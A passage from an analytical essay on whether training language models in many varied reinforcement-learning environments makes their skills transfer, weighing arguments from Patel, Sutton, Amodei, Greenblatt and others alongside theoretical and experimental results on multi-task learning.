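$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the paper's values of $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data, while people seem to need a hundred-thousandth or less.

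This is a strong argument against the idea that scaling alone would let a model learn language from as few words as a child hears. It applies less directly to environments, because the formula describes how well a model predicts text after training from scratch, whereas Amodei's defence depends on how quickly a trained model learns within one session.

### Sutton and the size of the world

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that scale with computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Amodei told Patel that his "big blob of compute" hypothesis is basically the same idea. Sutton draws a different conclusion from the idea, because he thinks training data made by people is human knowledge in another form.

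Sutton made this case in August 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Javed. Asked whether synthetic data could take models beyond the finite data on the internet, Sutton called it "a big mistake". Javed objected that people have to decide which data is good, and asked who would generate it if the engineers at every laboratory went on vacation. To teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does, a developer would first have to hire experts to work out what the training data should look like, which would be unnecessary if the drone learned from its own flights.

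Sutton's other objection is that any simulation is tiny compared with the world. No one can simulate what is going on in another person's mind, or all the friction and wear in a robot's motors. Under what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to use rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

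Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator and presumably went back to fix it several times when it didn't match real driving. He accepts simulators but wants agents to build their own and correct them from experience.

How much the size of the world matters depends on the work. A spreadsheet clone can reproduce a formula's behaviour exactly, so the world's size matters little for learning pivot tables. It matters more for learning what a particular finance director wants to see in the report. Sutton told Patel in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that people become useful at work because they encounter particular colleagues and clients whom nobody could have described to them in advance.

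Sutton also made a broader claim in that interview: "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, finds a solution to the problems in training. If several solutions would work, he sees nothing in the procedure that favours the one that also works on other problems. When a model does generalize well, he thinks it is because researchers kept trying things until they found a version that did. As evidence, he cites the fact that networks tend to lose old skills when they train on something new.

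Patel countered that language models had gone from struggling with arithmetic to solving olympiad problems. Sutton objected that nobody knows exactly what information these models had beforehand. He added that if only one method solves a whole class of problems, a model that finds it has not generalized, because there was no other solution to find.

That remark is close to an argument for varied environments. If training rules out enough narrow solutions, such as remembering where one menu is, gradient descent may find one that also works in an unfamiliar program. Sutton might not call this generalization, but it would be what a developer wanted. His better objection is that people cannot build enough variety to rule out the narrow solutions, at least for work that depends on other people's wishes.

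Like Mechanize's founders, Sutton is selling an alternative. He said in the Sequoia interview that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing.

### When the training produces the learner

In premise 3, Patel treats learning on the job and training in advance as alternatives. He leaves out the possibility that advance training teaches a model to learn on the job.

Suppose a developer collects slides from a hundred laboratories that use different stains and microscopes. In each task, the model gets a few labelled dots from one laboratory and has to sort the rest. It can only do well by making good use of the labelled dots, and the developer cares about that skill rather than about these particular laboratories. In a new laboratory, the model might then need just ten labelled dots and a comment from the biologist. If this worked, the training would have been worthwhile *and* the model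 would be able to learn part of the biologist's job.

This is in essence Amodei's reply, and in Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) he calls it an open empirical question how far such training generalizes. Something similar appears in Oak Lab's own plans. In ordinary training, an update changes weight $w_i$ by a step against its gradient $g_i$:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i g_i$$

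The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises, and $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the step. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that every weight should have its own step size, which the system learns. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the relevant parts of the network and leave the rest of its knowledge alone. Javed said that a developer couldn't add this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. During that training, the model would acquire both knowledge and a way to learn new things later.

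Sutton and Javed also want a long preparation that ends with a good learner. Javed said that any amount of pre-training and post-training is fine as long as the model keeps learning when people use it. They disagree with Amodei about whether current training methods can produce such a learner, and whether learning within a session is enough if the weights stay fixed.

The problem for Amodei's side is that a developer can give this reply after any number of environments, saying each time that the fast learner needs another thousand. The reply is worth something only if it implies that new skills take less practice as training goes on. The hundredth laboratory's slides should take fewer examples than the first's, and an unfamiliar accounting program should take fewer rollouts than the last unfamiliar one did. Patel says that even now each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write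 example solutions and grading criteria. If models need that much, it counts heavily against Amodei. But Patel's evidence for this is the job listings of companies that supply training data, and companies may well buy more than the minimum when a skill is profitable.

The choice in premise 2 may also be too sharp. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to an earlier Patel essay from June 2025, quotes a reply in which Greenblatt guessed that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He argued that reinforcement learning could work in much the same way. Models judged their own work less reliably than people and learned less from each update, but he regarded both as differences of degree and thought models were improving at both. If he is right, models may spend a long period learning on the job at a tenth of a person's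 speed, then at a fifth. Training in advance would still be very useful during that period, even with AGI a few years off.

Premise 4 has a related weakness, in that a model that can't learn on the job today might help researchers build one that can. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028 because he thought automated programmers would speed up research. Patel gave even odds by 2032. His disbelief in the automated Ilya is meant to answer Kokotajlo's argument, but it rests on an intuition that research requires the kind of learning models lack. People differ a lot on that intuition, and Patel's dilemma gives no independent reason to share it.

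### Teaching a skill once

Even a model that learns quickly might benefit from training in advance. Suppose it could learn an unfamiliar spreadsheet program in ten minutes, using a dollar's worth of compute, but forgot everything when the session ended. A developer that spent a million dollars on a spreadsheet environment would come out ahead after a million sessions. Over a billion sessions, the environment would cost a tenth of a cent per session.

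Patel himself says that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. Sutton similarly told Patel that copying would be "a huge savings", because a digital mind could learn something once and pass it to every copy, while each child has to learn about the world again.

However, Sutton's version doesn't require anyone to build an environment. One agent could learn accounting at a real company, and the developer could copy the result. A developer needs another reason to build a practice version of the software, and there are decent ones. A model can fail ten thousand times in a practice version without losing anyone's invoices, and customers expect a product to work on the first day. Airlines train pilots in simulators for similar reasons, even though pilots can clearly learn.

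People also need more preparation than Patel's remark about rehearsing software might suggest. Mowshowitz notes that an American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and a residency, and that in many jobs a new employee isn't profitable for years. Patel could reply that medical students still learn from far fewer cases than a model would need, which seems right. But that is a complaint about the amount of practice, and needing some training doesn't by itself show that a learner is deficient.

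Patel anticipated the argument that a skill needs to be taught only once. He agrees that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools such as browsers and terminals, and that sharing knowledge between copies will be one of AGI's great advantages. But he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company. An accountant has to know which manager approves late expenses and why the 2023 figures use a different format, and no shared training run can teach every copy such details for every firm.

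The economics of copying explain why a developer that already had a fast learner would still build an Excel clone, but they give no reason to think any developer has such a learner. It would help to know how much of a typical job is local in this way, but Patel's figure of a hundred things a day is an impression. By June 2026 he was saying that the amount varies by job, since many office tasks are common enough for developers to train on directly.

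### What purchases say about developers' expectations

Patel reasons from what the laboratories buy to what they believe, and from what they believe to how well models generalize. The second step is reasonable, since the laboratories have tested their models far more than outsiders have, though they could be mistaken. The first step is weak because a developer would buy many environments whether it believed models generalize well or poorly.

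The purchases are weak evidence of poor generalization. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 95% chance of buying thousands of environments if it expects poor generalization, and a 90% chance if it expects variety to produce general skill. Someone who starts out undecided should move from 50% to about 51% in favour of poor generalization after learning of the purchases. Patel's PowerPoint example is more specific, but it has an ordinary commercial explanation. A company that expected to automate AI research in three years would still want to sell software to consultants in the meantime.

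The details of the purchases would be more informative:

| Purchase | Developer expects coverage | Developer expects transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of software | The products its customers use most | Invented programs and odd games as well |
| Accuracy of a clone | Pays for menus that match the product | Pays for versions with menus and rules rearranged |
| A fiftieth spreadsheet environment | Worth buying while scores on spreadsheets still rise | Worth little unless its rules differ from the others |
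| A product changes its interface | Orders a new clone | Orders nothing unless scores fall |
| Environments for testing only | Similar to those used in training | From fields that training left out |

The public evidence on these environments is thin and mixed. Barber and Denain's interviewees described clones of commercial products, which look like attempts to cover the tasks models are used for. So do the listings that Patel found on the sites of the data suppliers Mercor and Surge. The listings were for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to produce template market research. Greenblatt bet that the environments used for Mythos look very different from its everyday use, which would point the other way, but he was guessing about their content.

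Patel also argues from how quickly competitors catch up, citing an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can copy data by collecting a model's answers through its public interface, but can't copy training tricks that way, so he concludes that data drives most of the progress. Even if he is right, this doesn't help much in judging whether models generalize, because a model trained on varied environments would give answers worth copying whether its skill came from transfer or from coverage.

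The most useful evidence would be how often AI developers buy new environments for software their models have already been trained on. An office worker who knows Slack needs perhaps a morning to get used to a redesign. If developers regularly had to buy new environments to restore a model's performance after changes of that size, it would be hard to argue that the earlier environments had taught it how to learn software. A laboratory could check this from its own records by comparing the number of rollouts needed for each redesign with the number needed for the original product.

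## Views between the two

Even if practice in environments falls well short of producing general competence, it could still lead to it indirectly. Several researchers accept that skills transfer to some extent but disagree about what developers can do with a model whose skills transfer only partly.

### Training researchers instead of general workers

One answer is that the model only has to be good at AI research. If it finds a better way for machines to learn, its successors can pick up the skills it lacks. Barnett and colleagues see replication training, in which models rebuild existing programs, as an intermediate step of this kind. They expect the resulting models to be able to write very complex software from a precise specification, but think they may still be poor at management or at planning outside software. They compare replication training to pre-training, which was itself needed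 before replication training could be tried. They don't say what the next method would be.

Greenblatt gave Patel a more detailed version in August 2026. He argued that AI research is easy to practise because a developer can ask a model to train something the size of GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight processors. A researcher trying to halve the training time can tell when she is halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close she is to a proof. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with each other. Greenblatt expects the transfer of skill from these small experiments to real research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". The hardest part to practise is deciding what to put into the largest training runs, because even a laboratory gets only a few tries at those.

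He also thinks research skill alone could transform the world. Models that were superb at designing chips, robots and factories could build a new economy while remaining mediocre at politics. Patel compared them to someone who arrives in the 18th century with steamships and Maxim guns but no idea how to handle Parliament.

Patel's objection to an "automated Ilya" applies here too, since such a researcher would lack a child's ability to learn. The best reply is that the researcher doesn't need to learn quickly as long as it can measure whether another system does. In the August interview, Patel described a suitable environment, in which the task is to train a small model that improves as it plays the same video game repeatedly. The researcher might need a million attempts to get good at this, but it can make them on a computer.

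This reply is weaker if the missing idea is a new goal instead of a better score on a known one. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, raised this problem in a September discussion with two other researchers (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). He compared AI progress to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which looked smooth but depended on many separate inventions. According to 张's Chinese account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill doubted that models trained in environments could find the next such invention, even if the environments were about AI research. If that invention required abandoning neural networks, running more copies of the models wouldn't help.

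John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that people in OpenAI's early days suspected next-token prediction would never produce intelligence, because the interesting parts of a text make up such a small share of the loss. An automated researcher in 2014 might have spent years optimizing something other than next-token prediction.

Learning from less experience is different, because researchers can already state that goal and test progress towards it. The danger is that a trick may do well in a small test but only work in small models or simple games. Patel has moved some way towards the bridge view. He introduced the August interview by saying Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that, once models can do the research, several years of AI progress could happen in one.

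There is now some evidence that models can speed up research before they can learn on the job. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

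Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research labour this would take. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. Suppose each used to provide half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. In Cotra's simple model, labour $L$ and compute for experiments $C$ matter equally to the rate of discovery:

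$$R \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ fixed, tripling $R$ takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her guess to about ten, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

If these figures are roughly right, most of the work of AI research doesn't require a child's ability to learn. But faster progress on well-defined tasks could come from many ordinary improvements, so it doesn't show that models can invent a new way to learn. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimate as a reason to expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather keep the AI systems that do its research than have the world's best human researchers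 working without AI. Such a system would be a real test of the bridge argument.

### Better environments as part of the trend

Greenblatt's argument about environments is separate from his argument about automated research, and more modest. At the start of 2025 he thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might cause a jump in capabilities. One sign would have been models succeeding half the time, by August, on programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that no such jump had come. The length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Task length was therefore growing about 6.5 times a year instead of the historical 3.3, which is fast, but the doubling time was only about a third shorter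 than the historical one.

Some people replied that the environments had been bad, and that progress would jump once companies bought good ones. Greenblatt answered them in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He expected better environments to drive a good deal of future progress, but thought they had already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He argued that a steady trend consists of many advances, each of which feels exceptional to the people working on it, and that progress would slow without the next one. He counted perhaps two advances in twenty years that had clearly broken the trend, large-scale deep learning and generative pre-training.

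Even if companies had barely started improving their environments, he argued, they would have to take the effort from other work that was probably almost as useful. A jump would require environments to be a much better use of money than whatever they replaced, and he saw little public evidence of that. He also did not expect a sudden change when models could build environments themselves, because models would first help people build mediocre ones and gradually take over more of the job.

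His rough cost estimates make it plausible that companies could have afforded far better environments than those of 2025. He thought a company might reasonably spend a twentieth of its budget on environments. For OpenAI, which he guessed would spend about $30 billion in 2025, that would be $1.5 billion. A billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He put the compute for training on one hard programming task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at ten cents to a dollar each, and suggested that spending a similar amount on building the environment could make sense.

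Greenblatt has since revised his forecast, though not mainly because of environments. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He also now expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because he thought companies would greatly increase training compute, mostly for pre-training. New models had twice exceeded his expectations. On programming tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas, they could handle projects about 20 times as long as those in METR's test suite, whereas he had expected a factor of four.

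Greenblatt attributed that gap to whether a model can check its own work. A model that can write its own tests can keep correcting its mistakes, so a bad decision rarely ruins a project. When it can't check its work, it has to rely on judgment, which researchers call taste. Greenblatt thought taste came mostly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and didn't carry over well to other fields. He also thought pre-training was improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall. So practice in a thousand programming environments might teach a model to persist and recover from mistakes in any field, without teaching it to judge which of two marketing plans is better.

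By August he was telling Patel that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats people at every job around 2033. If the first happened, he thought the second would probably follow within a year.

METR's estimate of twice the earlier pace is well above trend, which is evidence against the steady-trend view as a forecast of speed. It is weaker evidence against the claim about environments, because METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI doing research. But the effects of environments and AI research are difficult to separate, because models became useful researchers partly by practising in programming environments, and some of the work they now do is building more of these environments.

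### Learning from work after release

Patel's June 2026 essay accepts more of the case for environments than his December essay did. He thinks practice on checkable tasks is producing agents that can orient themselves in an unfamiliar problem, try several strategies and recover from a setback. He doubts that such practice is enough to win a Senate race in 1948 as Lyndon Johnson did, or to turn $100 million into SpaceX. Nobody can replay a Senate race a thousand times to find out which decision won it. Patel values training in environments because it makes a model good enough to be given real work, where it can learn the rest.

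One of Patel's reasons for doubt is a remark by Amodei, who told him that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, although he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because a model can lose track of a long text for technical reasons that have little to do with its ability to run a business for a year. According to 张, O'Neill in fact listed transfer to longer tasks among the reasons reinforcement learning has produced such steady gains.

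His stronger complaint is that models learn almost nothing from being used, even though he estimates that running them for users takes 30–50% of a laboratory's compute. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

Keeping everything in the context window would avoid the problem for a while, but it takes up far too much memory. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token of context adds 320 kilobytes. Training compressed 15 trillion tokens into the model's 70 billion 16-bit parameters, which is about 0.075 bits per token, or some 35 million times less. Patel therefore thinks lasting lessons have to go into the weights. But updating weights usually takes a lot of data. The coding tool Cursor updates a model from live use, but that model uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn only which suggested edits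 people accept.

The method Patel finds most promising is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has spent a week on a company's accounts and learned that a particular manager must approve late expenses. A copy with that week in its context acts as the teacher, and a copy without it is the student. The student attempts a similar task. In a simple version, each token $y_t$ that it writes gets the score

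$$s_t = \ln p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \ln p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely. If the student submits the expense without approval, a step to which it gave a probability of 50% and the teacher only 5%, that step scores ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. Tokens that both copies would have written anyway score near zero. GRPO, described earlier, would give every token in the failed attempt the same penalty. Self-distillation also needs no grader, provided the teacher learned the right lesson during the week. That makes it depend on in-context learning, one of the abilities that varied environments should improve.

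A student that makes an early mistake may end up in situations the teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's advice is of little use. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards. O'Neill described a more serious difficulty. 张 reports him saying that, after hundreds of small updates, both ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation make a model lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights so little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. If that holds up, Patel's favoured method doesn't do what he most wants it to do.

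Patel also describes a more speculative approach that he calls dreaming, in which a model builds its own environments to rehearse a particular user's work. He points to EfficientZero, a system that could probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it played dozens of simulated games for every step of the real one. A company is much harder to simulate accurately than an Atari game. If dreaming worked, environments would still be central to training.

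Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up and absorb what it learned. It would then repeat this with progressively less familiar work. In his reply, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, O'Neill accepts that training is extremely wasteful but argues that the gap measures the wrong learning process. Their views may be closer than this suggests, since Patel's plan also relies on a wastefully trained model learning quickly once it starts work.

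### Excellent inside environments and unreliable outside

In the September discussion, Patel asked what technical reason would best explain the world still being fairly ordinary in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model company Zyphra, described AI that is extremely good at anything people put into a benchmark or an environment but keeps failing in the real world. Each achievement would look like a turning point beforehand and change surprisingly little afterwards, as happened with chess. For this to last, he said, the ability to learn new tasks would have to be absurdly hard to generalize, and continual learning would have to stay unsolved.

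Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because he already sees reinforcement learning generalize in practice. He gave no example with that answer, but Schulman later mentioned transfer from checkable to less checkable tasks, which Amodei also reports. According to 张, Schulman said there had been no reason to expect this transfer. The transfer so far is encouraging, but without such a reason, researchers have little basis for predicting how far it will go.

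Schulman's explanation for how 2036 could be ordinary was that each release fixes some weaknesses, and the remaining ones then hold up the work. A new model amazes people and they declare that AGI has arrived, but after a month or so it starts to seem dumb. He couldn't say how many times this cycle would repeat.

It would be very hard to distinguish either story from successful generalization using benchmark scores alone. A model could complete every task in every office clone, and its developer would discover the problem only when customers put it to work. Telling the difference would require checking whether the gap between the model's performance on practice tasks and on real work shrinks from one release to the next.

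Schulman expected a usable version of an AI remote worker in about a year, good at some things and less good at others. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain so many scattered, unusual tasks. He expected AI that surpasses top experts in about five years, but later in fields that models could learn in principle but that nobody had bothered to devote compute to. If transfer were as strong as Amodei hopes, few fields would need their own compute. Millidge seems to expect both real transfer and a long period of filling in what it misses.

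### The factual questions in dispute

Apart from differences over what to call AGI, these disagreements come down to a handful of factual questions:

1. **Does performance in unfamiliar environments keep rising as training includes more kinds of environment?** Amodei and Barnett's group need it to rise a long way. In Millidge's failure scenario it levels off while scores in familiar environments continue to improve.
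2. **Do models need less practice for each new skill than they did for the last?** If not, Patel and Sutskever are right that developers are adding skills one at a time, however many they add.
3. **Does judgment transfer as well as persistence does?** Greenblatt's April observations suggest that it doesn't yet. Running a business or a campaign depends on it, and so does choosing which large experiment to run.
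4. **Can models that excel at measurable research find a new way to learn?** The bridge view requires this only if existing methods prove insufficient. O'Neill doubts it, and METR's evidence of faster progress doesn't settle the matter.
5. **Can a model learn lasting lessons from a small amount of real work without losing older skills?** Patel's plan for 2027 depends on this. A model that learned well enough within a single session would need it less.
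6. **How much recent progress came from the variety of environments?** Pre-training, mid-training, extra compute and AI research labour all improved over the same period, so a better model is not by itself evidence for any one of them.

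## When varied training should transfer: theory and experiments in games

Greenblatt and Zhang expect varied practice to teach a model how to learn, because remembered habits stop working when the rules keep changing. Whether this happens depends largely on what each strategy costs. Suppose that memorizing one spreadsheet program takes up an amount $c$ of a model's capacity, and that a general method for finding commands takes up an amount $G$ however many programs there are. Memorizing $N$ programs costs $Nc$, so the general method is cheaper once

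$$N > \frac{G}{c}$$

If $G$ is 500 times $c$, a model that practises in 400 programs may memorize them, while one that practises in 600 would use less capacity by learning to navigate programs in general. Real training has no such clear threshold, because it adjusts what the model already does and never directly compares how much capacity each approach needs. But the example shows how adding environments could change the kind of skill a model learns.

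It also suggests several reasons why varied training might not transfer. The environments may have too little in common for any general method to exist. They may all share a feature that the developer didn't notice, such as a search box in the same corner, so that a shortcut works throughout training. A very large model may have so much capacity that memorizing stays easy. Finally, the model may never try a general method, in which case training can't reinforce it.

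### Learning what related tasks have in common

The classic formal result comes from *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in a journal in 2000). Baxter's learner uses many tasks to choose a set of candidate solutions, then searches only within that set when it gets a new task. In handwriting recognition, for example, correcting for small rotations helps with every character, so a learner that has discovered this has less to learn about the next one. Baxter describes an earlier experiment in which a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters, and the researchers then used that measure unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

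The theorem concerns how many tasks are enough. Let $Q$ be a probability distribution over tasks. (Baxter calls this the "environment", in a different sense from the one used here.) The learner gets $n$ tasks drawn from $Q$, with $m$ examples of each, and chooses a set of solutions $\mathcal{H}$ from a family of such sets $\mathbb{H}$. Errors run from 0 to 1. Write $\hat{\text{er}}(\mathcal{H})$ for the lowest error that solutions in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve on each task's training examples, averaged over the $n$ tasks. Write $\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})$ for the lowest error they can achieve on a new task from $Q$, again on average. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\mathcal{H}$ in the family satisfies

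$$\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) \le \hat{\text{er}}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$$

provided that

$$n \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_1}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}, \qquad m \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_2}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how much choice the learner has. $C_1$ counts sets of solutions that differ in how well they suit the possible tasks, and $C_2$ counts the different ways to solve $n$ tasks with solutions from a single set. Both count options as the same if they differ by no more than $\varepsilon/32$.

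With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first condition requires about 130,000 tasks even if $C_1$ is only 1. But the theorem gives a sufficient number, so a learner may need far fewer.

The more useful part is how the requirement changes with the number of tasks. Baxter applies the theorem to a neural network with $W$ weights that compute $k$ shared features, plus a small separate output for each task. Ignoring constants, the examples needed per task grow like

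$$m \sim k + \frac{W}{n}$$

With invented values of $k = 100$ and $W = 1{,}000{,}000$, a learner with one task needs about a million examples. With 1,000 tasks it needs about 1,100 examples per task, and with a million tasks it needs about 101 per task. Once it has learned the features, a new task takes only about 100 examples.

Baxter's theorem gives a precise version of the claim Amodei's side needs, that each new skill takes less practice once the model has learned enough others. But the number of training tasks in its guarantee grows in proportion to $W$. For a model with a trillion weights, the guarantee would require trillions of tasks, so the theorem can't explain why a million environments should be enough for a language model.

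For this dispute, it matters more that the guarantee applies only to new tasks drawn from $Q$, the distribution that supplied the training tasks, and only to the average error across them. If $Q$ consists of clones of office software, the theorem covers another office program but not a Senate campaign. If the average error is 0.05, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 0.5 or more, and customers might care most about those tasks. Baxter adds that low error isn't assured unless the family $\mathbb{H}$ contains a set of solutions that suits most of the tasks.

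### A threshold in a small model

Baxter's theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training would find the shared solution when memorizing is also possible. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough that they could calculate what a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalist would each do.

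Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. The prompt contains up to 15 pairs $(\mathbf{x}_j, y_j)$, where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is a list of eight random numbers and $y_j = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_j$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The model has to predict $y$ for the next $\mathbf{x}$. To do this well, it has to estimate $\mathbf{w}$ from these pairs, which is a form of in-context learning. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on $M$ different tasks and tested them on new ones.

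A perfect memorizer knows the $M$ training tasks $\mathbf{w}^{(1)},\ldots,\mathbf{w}^{(M)}$ and assumes that the hidden list is one of them. Its estimate is an average of the stored lists, in which a list counts for more if it fits the pairs in the prompt:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\right)^2\right)$$

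A perfect generalist assumes only that the eight numbers come from a normal distribution. It uses ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a line to noisy data:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{gen}} = \left(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ stacks the $\mathbf{x}_j$ from the prompt as rows, $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of answers, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The memorizer has to store every training task, which takes 262,144 numbers for 32,768 tasks, while the generalist stores none.

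With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizer, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it began to move towards ridge regression, and the researchers found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Giving the model more examples of the same tasks made it more of a memorizer below the threshold, but better at new tasks above it.

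So the benefit of further training depended on how varied the tasks already were. A smaller transformer trained on about a thousand tasks or fewer first approached the general method, then drifted away from it. The point of closest approach came later in training as the number of tasks, $M$, grew, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. Training for longer on too few tasks could therefore turn a fairly good learner into a memorizer.

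The result is a counterexample, at least in a very small world, to the strong form of Sutton's claim that gradient descent has no tendency to prefer solutions that work on other problems. Above the threshold, training produced something close to the generalist, even though the memorizer would still have scored better on the training tasks.

These experiments offer less support for Bricken's suggestion that bigger models will learn faster even without more environments. Adding layers or making them wider raised the number of tasks needed, presumably because a larger model has more room to memorize. The threshold in the smaller transformer was only about 2,900 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered the threshold, while using tasks with more than eight hidden numbers raised it. Language models differ from these transformers in too many ways for anyone to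 convert the thresholds into a number of environments.

The tasks that Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new" are new in the sense that no training task had the same hidden numbers. But those numbers came from the same normal distribution as the ones in the training tasks, and the relationship was always linear in eight dimensions, so the experiment didn't test whether a model above the threshold could also fit a curve.

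### Environments that look alike

Practice in an environment is harder to analyse, because each action affects what happens next. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved that a learner can fail even when the environments are similar and the conditions look favourable.

An environment $M$ has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R_M(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and probabilities $T_M(s,a)$ for the next state. An episode lasts $H$ steps. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $V_M^s(\pi)$ is its expected total reward from state $s$ onwards, which always lies between 0 and 1. Environments are drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The learner has to either find a policy that does well on average across $\mathcal{D}$ or use its training to solve a new environment from $\mathcal{D}$ much faster than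 it could without that training.

Malik and colleagues first require all the environments to have the same states and actions. For any two environments $M_i$ and $M_j$, the rewards for a given action in a given state may differ by at most $\xi_r$ and the probabilities of what follows by at most $\xi_{tr}$:

$$|R_{M_i}(s,a)-R_{M_j}(s,a)| \le \xi_r, \qquad \text{TV}\big(T_{M_i}(s,a),\,T_{M_j}(s,a)\big) \le \xi_{tr}$$

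TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two environments give to any event. The researchers then add that a single policy $\pi^*$ must be within $\alpha$ of the best possible in every environment, when it begins from the starting state $s_0$:

$$\max_{\pi} V_M^{s_0}(\pi) - V_M^{s_0}(\pi^*) \le \alpha$$

Malik and colleagues give the name Weak Proximity to these requirements taken together: the environments are alike, and one strategy works in all of them. The proof shows that under these conditions, in the worst case, no algorithm can find a policy that generalizes in a reasonable number of trials, meaning a number that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of actions, the length of the episode and the number of features that describe a state. This holds even if the learner can sample unlimited environments and try any action in any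 state without first reaching it, and each environment is easy to solve by itself.

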